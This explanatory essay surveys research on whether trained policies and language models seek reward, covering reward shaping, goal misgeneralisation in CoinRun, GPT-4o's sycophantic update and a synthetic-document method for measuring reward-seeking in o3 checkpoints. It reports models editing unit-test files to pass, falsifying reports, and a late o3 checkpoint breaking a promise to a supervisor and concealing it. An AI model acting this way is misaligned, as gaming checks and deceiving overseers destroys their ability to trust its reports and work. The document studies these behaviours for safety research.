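Suppose four places on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and there is no discounting. Each step forward earns 3 and each step back loses 3, so riding in circles earns nothing overall. Every route from the first place to the goal earns 9 in total, however long it is, so the extra reward doesn't change which route is best. If the bicycle lost nothing for going back, it could earn 3 on every lap forever.

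Ng's group proved that adding rewards of this form never changes the best policy, and that adding any other kind changes it in some environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first result to Porteus in 1975 and point out that the second needs an extra assumption about how states lead to one another. Because the first result holds for any choice of Φ, infinitely many reward functions fit even a perfect policy equally well, and nobody could tell from its behaviour which one the developers had used.

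Developers often use shaping rewards without this guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work on robots has used simpler shaping rewards that may change the best policy. The penalty for thirst may also change it, because the agent receives the penalty on every step it stays thirsty, so too large a penalty could divert the agent from eating.

### Means that become ends

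OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes what is now the standard example of a reward that didn't match what its developers wanted. In *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, so they trained an agent on the score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players.

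The targets were a means of getting boats around the course. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can ruin a policy. Its model has three states. The agent usually waits in a starting state worth 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state worth −1, and then a goal worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the start. Each attempt to leave the start succeeds with a small probability ε. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

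Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always heads for the goal earns an average of 0.97 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting to leave the start. Suppose also that the developer's reward function is correct except that it assigns 5 instead of −1 to the intermediate state. Under this function, heading for the goal earns 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, and by the developer's true values it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

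Reward functions learned from people's choices are prone to this error. People often choose a course of action for what they expect it to lead to, but the usual method treats their choices as evidence of how good each moment is in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons between single steps, this method can reward each state for the future expected to follow it. They cite an experiment with *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

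Their theorem about slight errors covers only the three-state model. They expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat, but they leave a general proof to future work. Singh's experiments show that rewarding a means to the goal can also help, so the danger depends on the environment and the size of the reward.

More capable models haven't removed the gap between what a reward measures and what developers want. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them directly from the researchers involved. They argue that large pretrained models still exploit badly specified objectives, and that their abilities can make the problem worse.

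### Withdrawing a model that scored well

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company reported in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

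Before the release, the model had done well in automated evaluations, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

In this episode, OpenAI treated the ratings as evidence of quality and stopped trusting them when they proved misleading. It relied on measured approval when it released the model, and overrode the people whose judgement turned out to be better. But a company trying to maximise ratings for their own sake would have had no reason to withdraw a model just because it had learned to please people.

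OpenAI changed the reward in the training system when it disliked the result, so that reward wasn't what the company was maximising throughout. OpenAI could still have been maximising something else, such as its long-term reputation. But almost any pair of decisions fits some utility function after the fact, so this claim means little unless it also predicts the company's next decision.

### Whether researchers maximise reward

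Even if Turner is right that policies don't aim at reward, the researchers who design reinforcement learning algorithms may be optimising for it. They try to invent methods that produce policies with higher returns, and they compare methods by their benchmark scores.

A researcher who tries twenty versions of an algorithm and publishes the one with the highest score has selected for that score, whatever the motive. But researchers value high scores mainly as evidence that a method is good, and they also want methods that need less computing power and data, produce smaller networks, and work on many tasks without adjustment. An ordinary program written to play a particular Atari game well could earn a high return without interesting anyone in the field.

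The score developers care about is often different from the training reward. In Atari games, developers clipped rewards during training to get better results on the unclipped scores. In *CoastRunners*, the agent earned a very high training reward, but OpenAI's researchers published the result as a failure.

More precisely, researchers select for algorithms that can raise whatever reward someone gives them. If research keeps favouring methods that find higher-scoring behaviour, including behaviour earlier methods would have missed, later policies may still resemble ideal reward maximisers more closely than today's do. Developers could rely less on the exploration argument, for instance, as exploration improved. This is a conjecture about where research is heading.

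### Adding an outer loop

Developers can automate part of this selection. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this can change what a learner does even when its reward stays the same. They used population-based training, which also tuned the learning rate in the *IMPALA* experiment. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of a population of learners with copies from the best 20% and randomly varies the learners' settings.

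In one test, each learner repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 0.5 more on the current step, whatever it did on the last step, but cooperating adds 1 to its reward on the next step. Krueger's group trained the learners with the basic policy gradient and a discount factor of 0, so only the immediate reward counted. Such learners should defect, and without the outer loop they almost always did.

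The outer loop instead favours cooperation. If a learner cooperates with probability p on every step, its average reward is (p − 1)/2, which rises from −0.5 for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation. A learner that usually cooperates therefore scores higher when the program compares learners, and the program copies it. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and the learners often ended up cooperating when populations were large and comparisons were frequent.

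They expected the outer loop to matter because it judges learners over a longer period than the inner updates do. To check this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient on the total reward over each interval. With this outer loop, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training had produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, probably because a learner that cooperates now usually cooperated on the previous step too and so has a higher reward.

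That second route doesn't require an outer loop. Ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 also learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, apparently because its past and present moves were correlated. This happened only when the experimenters started it with a particular memory and first move; otherwise it always learned to defect.

A further experiment simulated a news recommender. The system had to predict which articles users would click, but its recommendations also changed users' interests and affected which users came back. It could therefore score better by predicting well or by ending up with users who were easier to predict. The experiment used 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the users faster and changed their interests more overall. At the same level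 of accuracy, it caused larger changes than ordinary training only once accuracy was above 60%. The simulation was crude and was built so that recommendations would change users, so only the difference between the two kinds of training is evidence.

Krueger's group also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment would benefit the next learner to arrive. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although learners in populations of ten still cooperated up to 20% of the time when the program compared them at every step. Moving learners didn't help in the news simulation.

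These learners were too simple to represent reward or plan for the future. They acted as if they cared about later rewards because the outer loop had kept the learners that behaved this way. Giving a policy a short horizon may therefore not make it safe, although Cohen's remark about an agent that cares only about the next hour might suggest that it would. People can also act as the outer loop. If a company kept whichever model retained the most users over a year, it could select for habits that no single conversation had rewarded.

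### Searching for the learning algorithm

A search program can also choose the learning algorithm itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes a program that found a complete update rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. The rule used its own alternative to value estimates. Although the search used only toy environments, agents trained with the rule also learned to play Atari games reasonably well.

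Five years later, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach in a system called DiscoRL. Its update rule is a neural network that, as *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) explains, produces target probabilities for the agent's actions and targets for its predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. Agents learn with this rule in many environments, and the system adjusts the rule to increase their returns.

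DiscoRL is a counterexample to Drexler's claim that research, not reward, improves reinforcement learning algorithms. Its update rule improved because agents that used it earned more reward, and no person had to approve each change. DiscoRL's inventors suggest that automated methods could lead the design of such algorithms in future.

His broader distinction between levels still holds, because the agents' returns are a training signal for the rule, just as rewards are for a policy. Like a policy, the rule may work badly outside the conditions of the search. For instance, the search that produced the released version used single-agent environments, so it did not select for learning well alongside other learners.

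DiscoRL's developers still chose the environments and the measure of success for the automated search, and decided that the resulting rule was worth releasing. If they had found that it raised returns by exploiting a bug in one of the games, they could have fixed the game and run the search again.

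## What trained policies pursue and whether it amounts to a utility function

Turner argued that if the goal an agent must reach is always red during training, then training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Experimenters can find out which one a policy learned by testing it afterward in environments where the goal and red things are in different places.

### A coin that moved

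In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on *CoinRun*, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

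Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie along the way. Armstrong's group thinks the trained agent's small lead probably came from dodging monsters and pits. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The group was testing a proprietary remedy and so had an interest in showing a problem, but its results fit the original finding. The original study scored its agent differently from this one, so their failure rates aren't comparable.

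Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more variation helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze. An agent that always found cheese in the top right corner during training learned to go to that corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

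Sometimes training doesn't settle which goal is the right one. Another maze agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In a game where the reward came from opening chests with keys, the agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The reward function was correct, but the agent had learned to pursue keys as a goal rather than just as a means of opening chests.

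The *CoinRun* network also had a value output, whose predictions were highest at the end of a level and were not discernibly affected by the coin. When Langosco's group let the agent pass through the end wall, it reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the value output was highest just before the wall. One training run, with a reward for getting the coin, had therefore produced a policy that moved right and a value estimate that was highest for touching the wall. The value estimate was thus a misleading guide to the policy's goal.

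### Signals and plans inside the network

Researchers can also look for goals inside a network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identifies 11 channels, or internal grids of numbers, that seem to track the position of the cheese. The experimenters could steer the policy towards a square of their choice by editing these numbers, without moving the cheese or retraining the network. They measured success by the probability that the policy followed the path to that square, normalised and averaged over all squares. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave a score of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself scored higher, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

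These signals causally influence where the policy goes, which is better evidence of a goal than success in training. But they represent a place in the maze, not reward or a process that assigns it.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, tests whether a policy can plan towards a goal, because the player can't pull boxes and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a recurrent network trained on the puzzle with a model-free algorithm has an internal plan. This plan predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead and helps to cause them. Training also encourages the network to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

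*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that changing the agent's internal plans changes its behaviour. The agent's planning resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) locates channels that represent planned moves in each direction. The paper also cites an earlier result that giving the network extra computation, by showing it the first screen ten times, raised its success rate by 4.7%.

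These networks illustrate Demski's point that selection can produce a controller that searches. However, the plans these studies found are about moves and boxes, and a policy can plan well in those terms without representing reward.

### Why small agents can't settle the question

These experiments are strong evidence against inferring a policy's goal from its training reward. The *CoinRun* agent earned high rewards throughout training, all of them for reaching the coin, but it later ran past the coin.

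Someone who accepts Cohen's way of speaking could still say that the agent wants reward and mistakenly believes it comes from the right-hand wall. But nothing in the game could have taught the network about a training system, so its failure to seek reward is weak evidence about policies that can represent their training.

The effect of varied training also fits the argument that diverse training selects for reward-seeking. Once coins appeared in enough places, moving right earned less reward than following the coin, so training favoured following the coin, which was the closest thing to reward in the network's input. A language model may have information about the grader that scores its tasks, which is closer to reward than the coin was.

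### When behaviour counts as maximising something

For any policy, we can construct a utility function that the policy maximises by assigning 1 to exactly what it does and 0 to everything else. We can do the same for a stone by assigning 1 to lying still. Saying that a policy has a utility function is therefore informative only if we restrict the functions we allow, for example to simple ones or ones that depend on certain outcomes.

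MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well the assumption that a policy is pursuing some utility U predicts its actions, compared with a random guess. For a single decision, they consider imaginary policies that choose action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of a in s)

At β = 0, the choice is random, and as β increases, the best action becomes more and more likely. The measure uses whichever β gives the best predictions:

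goal-directedness = highest average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1/number of actions)]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is about 0.69, which predicts the same 80%. The average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

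A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott's group suggests making the score negative for such behaviour if we want to distinguish it from seeking the cheese.

The measure is informative only if the utility depends on something other than the policy's own actions. If the utility can be any function of those actions, every policy that never chooses at random gets the highest possible score, so we would learn very little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. To use the measure, experimenters must also run other policies in the same environment, and it may take too much computing power for large systems.

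Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing it. In a small grid world, MacDermott's group enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the best policy's score for pursuing that goal fell because more policies would have reached it. The policy still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares, because it always went there.

Langosco and colleagues used a related test, which estimates the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some square rather than from a device following a simple table of reactions. For paths they constructed to head competently for the place where the goal used to be, the probability was 99.99%. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was 6.7%. The test can therefore detect goal-directed behaviour even when the goal is not the intended one.

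Neither test can detect reward-seeking from ordinary training behaviour alone. If completing a task fully determines the reward, a theorem by MacDermott and colleagues implies that a policy will look at least as directed towards completing the task as towards the reward. Experimenters would have to separate the two, as they did when they moved the coin.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

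Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, has the same problem. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, including perfect play.

Ambiguity matters more when two reward functions agree on everything observed so far but disagree in new situations. In the original *CoinRun* levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain perfect play equally well, and more levels of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

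Armstrong and colleagues found that one binary choice by a person was enough to identify the goal, which the original rewards couldn't do. Their algorithm was given new levels without rewards and generated both explanations. A person then picked the right one by choosing between two images. After further training on that explanation, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

### Preferences in language models

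Researchers can ask language models about their preferences directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. Because the list yields 124,750 possible pairs, a program chose the most informative ones to ask about.

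They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted these numbers to the choices:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Preferences were circular in less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes as models grew. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

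This is good evidence that larger models answer such questions more consistently, but weaker evidence that they want anything. If we asked a model which of two cities had more people, its answers would probably also form a consistent ranking, and better models would make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't show that the model wanted people to move to larger cities. The free-form questions come closer to testing choices, but the model still only has to name an option.

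### How wording and order change the utilities

The paper's best-known results are its "exchange rates" between lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They never asked the model to make this trade. They fitted a curve to its utilities for saving N people from each country,

U(N) = a × ln N + b

and worked out which numbers had equal utility. This calculation can magnify small differences. Suppose that saving one Japanese person has a utility 0.5 higher than saving one American. If a is 1, one Japanese life is worth e^0.5, or about 1.6, American lives. If a is 0.2, the figure is about 12. A model that pays little attention to numbers can therefore seem to value lives very unequally.

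A reader who reran part of the experiment found that the results depended heavily on the wording. The original question might offer a choice between saving 600 people of one religion and 500 of another, without saying what happens to the people not chosen. When the reader stated that those people would die, the exchange rate fell from 6.2 to 1.7 between American and Japanese lives, and from 5.9 to 1.4 between Christian and atheist lives. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models.

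Mazeika replied that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates. That shows the results are reproducible with one wording, but not that they would hold with another. He said the questions were meant to compare pieces of news about the world rather than mutually exclusive choices. He also agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

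The order of the options also affects which one a model picks. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, the larger Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker bias, and GPT-4o had little or none. If a model always picks the first option, averaging its answers across both orders makes it look perfectly indifferent. Some of the apparent growth in preferences with scale could therefore come from a decline in order bias. Mazeika's group instead interprets order effects as how models express indifference when they have to choose.

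Roles can also change a model's preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* reports that price alone predicted Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices when it was told to act as a student and choose the most budget-friendly option. A consistent ranking may therefore come from the role or the prompt and disappear in the next conversation.

### Whether models work for what they prefer

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect behaviour. They first replicated the main finding in seven newer models. Fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of choices that hadn't been used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

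If the utilities motivated the models, the models should have worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly. But judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

The models could do better work when asked. Work written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped.

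When winning would fund something harmful that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, the models' work won only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored work, even after the researchers removed refusals. Consequences can therefore affect the quality of a model's work, but the measured utilities didn't predict that quality in the main test. The judges were also language models, and the writers may not have believed in the sponsor. Still, the experiment makes it hard to treat a ranking from forced choices as a utility function that guides behaviour in general.

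### Learned utility functions

Some future agents may have something closer to a real utility function, because they will need one to compare plans. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that developers won't be able to write the function by hand for complicated real-world goals, so agents will have to learn it.

He illustrates this with an agent meant to maximise the number of paperclips. If its utility depends on what it observes, it does best by staring at paperclips and loses utility whenever it looks away to make more. If its utility depends on its internal model of the world, developers have to know in advance how that model will represent paperclips, and the utility function may stop working when the agent learns to represent the world differently. Chess and Go avoid the problem because their rules define both the possible positions and what counts as winning.

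A learned utility function can change with experience. Developers could correct it with new examples, but it could also drift or generalise badly. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted utility will tend to find plans whose utility the function overestimates. Millidge expects this to make extreme optimisation incoherent, which would limit how effectively an agent could pursue a strange goal.

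That may be too reassuring. The *CoinRun* agent learned the wrong goal and pursued it competently, although it wasn't a planner with a separate utility function. Errors in a learned utility function could be just as systematic. His argument also applies mainly to agents that score possible futures explicitly, and a policy that maps observations directly to actions may have no such function to learn.

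Some people expect capable agents to become consistent because inconsistent ones lose out. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Millidge replies that consistency takes computing power, and so does finding a profitable series of trades. An agent might sensibly tolerate some inconsistency if removing it would take more computing power than the losses justify. Large language models rarely show circular preferences, so they can be fairly consistent within one type of question, but the framing results show much less consistency across contexts.

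### Utility without reward, and reward without utility

Even a policy with a perfectly consistent utility function needn't care about reward. Millidge's paperclip maximiser would care about paperclips, whatever signal had trained it. Hutter's ideal agent has reward as its utility only because it is defined that way. Mazeika and colleagues measured models' preferences about things like lives, policies and money. They suspect that models share these preferences because they learned from similar text before reinforcement learning, which would make reward an unlikely source for many of them.

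A policy could also seek reward without having a general utility function. The network that learned to play slot machines chooses levers based on the payouts it has observed, but it has no preferences about anything else. A language model might work out what its grader rewards in coding tasks, ignore graders in conversation, and make inconsistent trade-offs between the two.

Changing the scoring rule and telling the policy would distinguish reward-seekers from other policies, as with the two *Pong* players. Experimenters can't tell the *CoinRun* agent about a new scoring rule, because it can learn about one only through further training. They can tell a language model what its grader will reward.

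## Whether language models trained by reinforcement act on what their grader rewards

The obvious way to test a language model for reward-seeking is to state in its prompt what the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. But a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe a way to avoid this problem. They train the model further to change its beliefs about its grader, so the test prompts don't need to mention grading.

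They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be whatever scores the model's answers in training, an evaluation grader, or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model may seek reward when it writes code but not when it chats, so a measurement applies only to the kind of task it was taken on.

### Two beliefs in conflict

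The method is called synthetic document finetuning. It starts with an invented world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders give higher scores to Python code that builds lists with "comprehensions", a compact notation, than to code that uses loops. A language model writes about 4,600 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and training manuals. The model under study then learns to predict their text, much as it earlier learned from real documents. The documents describe what graders prefer and leave out how AI models behave, because the model might simply copy any behaviour it read about.

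Most of the tests concern three style choices: using comprehensions or loops, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. Both options are equally correct in each case, and all three choices come up in a wide range of Python programs.

Teaching a model only that its grader likes comprehensions isn't enough to show whether it aims to please the grader. If it starts writing them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark's team calls this inference "belief transfer" and found it in early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the regulation and switched to comprehensions. Models with other loyalties shifted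 by about the same amount, so the test couldn't identify any model's aim.

The researchers therefore set two preferences against each other. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when users prefer them)

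If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 points towards the style the grader rewards. A wish to please users can't explain this, because the copy that wrote more comprehensions had learned that users prefer loops. Reading a lot about comprehensions could make a model use them more, but both copies read about them equally often, so the effect should cancel out.

A gap in percentage points can mislead when a rate is already close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, therefore reports most gaps in log-odds:

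gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Going from 45% to 54% multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and gives a gap of 0.36. Going from 90% to 99% is also a change of nine points, but it multiplies the odds by 11 and gives a gap of 2.4.

### Models with known loyalties

To test whether the gap detects what a model aims at, the researchers needed models whose aims they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they had the model role-play acting for one authority as it worked through files containing conflicting requests. They kept the runs in which it did what that authority wanted, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the authority appeared to be its own aim, and trained it on the edited runs.

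On short Python problems, each model favoured the authority it was trained to satisfy in every comparison. For example, when choosing between comprehensions and loops, the model trained to satisfy the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points. On three further evaluations, the method also identified the models trained to satisfy the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to satisfy users slightly favoured the grader.

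*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this result to that model rather than the method. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four evaluations but didn't reverse the preference on three of them. This explanation is plausible, but it means that changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its absolute size. The planted loyalties also came from a fairly small amount of imitation, so detecting them doesn't guarantee that the method can detect motives that developed over a long reinforcement learning run.

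### The grader's growing influence on o3

The main experiment uses four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. These are copies of the model saved during reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before OpenAI gave it any safety training. The researchers compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law, which has little relevance to how a model writes code. They made 36 versions of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each pair.

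Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever authority the grader was up against. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The average hides differences between evaluations, however. For the four evaluations that the researchers had also used on the models with known loyalties, the estimated probabilities that the gap grew are:

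| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding after a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer coding exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |

In the ethical-dilemma tasks, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. The other ten evaluations present choices such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but only the style of the code counts towards the gap. In these evaluations, 20 of the 30 probabilities exceed 0.95. The researchers don't know why the rise was weaker in some settings. The models may seek reward less there, or they may recall the documents less often.

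### Other explanations for the rise

The flat gaps between the other authorities are a limited control, because they could also occur if o3 had slightly favoured the grader from the start and only became better at applying what it read. Its small preference for the grader would then show up more strongly at later checkpoints, while gaps that started near zero would stay near zero.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives some evidence against this. When asked directly, every checkpoint could accurately say what the grader preferred. However, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents more often while it worked. On the ten added evaluations, it did so in about 11% of the longest-reasoning samples, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the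 average gap still grew with a probability of at least 0.997. But on the ten added evaluations, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's samples, and none on some evaluations, so the check rests on little data.

When o3 mentioned the documents in its reasoning, it nearly always mentioned the grader's preferences and almost never anyone else's. Training might have made the grader more memorable to o3 without making it more important, though the two effects may be hard to separate in practice. The model loyal to OpenAI's leadership could recall EU law's preference only 27% of the time after learning both preferences, but 100% of the time after training on the EU documents alone. It could evidently learn the fact, and its loyalty seems to have affected what it recalled.

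A more serious difficulty is that the test in which the prompt states the grader's preference gave a different answer. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoints shifted towards the grader, but the gaps didn't grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and often shrank. The researchers give good reasons to distrust this test. Models sometimes identified the conflict as a trap, one chose the users' style because it thought graders would reward that, and the late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions in prompts. But the researchers also distrust the test because they expected reward-seeking to rise. Someone without that expectation would be less sure that it rose, since only one of the two methods shows a rise.

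In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader suggested that the document method could also fail if models learned to distrust what they read in training. The researchers looked for expressions of doubt in about 80,000 samples and found one, from a model trained to cheat. They could only detect doubts that the models put into words, and they don't assume that the method will keep working on more capable models.

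### Keeping a promise when the grader rewards honesty

A model gives up nothing by choosing one style of quotation mark over another, so a style gap could come from using the grader's preference as a tie-breaker. Højmark and colleagues also ran a test with more at stake. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks whatever the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The models then faced a coding task that they could finish only with a certain editing tool, and to get access to the tool they had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

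| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewards completion made little difference to the late checkpoint, which had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents. After learning that the grader rewards honesty, it usually kept its promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. By default, it seems to have acted as though the grader rewarded only completion, which was presumably true of many tasks in its training. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they made honesty more prominent.

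In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and mark an unfinished task as failed. It made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user.

The situation closely resembles those in the documents, which might have made the belief unusually easy to apply. In a second test, the models had to decide whether to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one, so the late checkpoint's dependence on the grader isn't limited to one scenario. But two scenarios are still limited evidence about its honesty in general.

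### Models that learned to cheat

If the gap measures reward-seeking, training that teaches a model to cheat on tests might increase it. Redwood Research had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks with unit tests as the only grader. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

Højmark and colleagues measured these models before and after that training. When the models chose between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster. Most other evaluations also showed increases, although Kimi's gaps after a promise were smaller or negative, with wide margins of error.

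This is good evidence that the method detects something real, because the documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. The models changed their style, including their quotation marks, to suit a grader. A fixed habit, such as skipping difficult tests, wouldn't cause that, so they had apparently learned something more general than how to edit test files.

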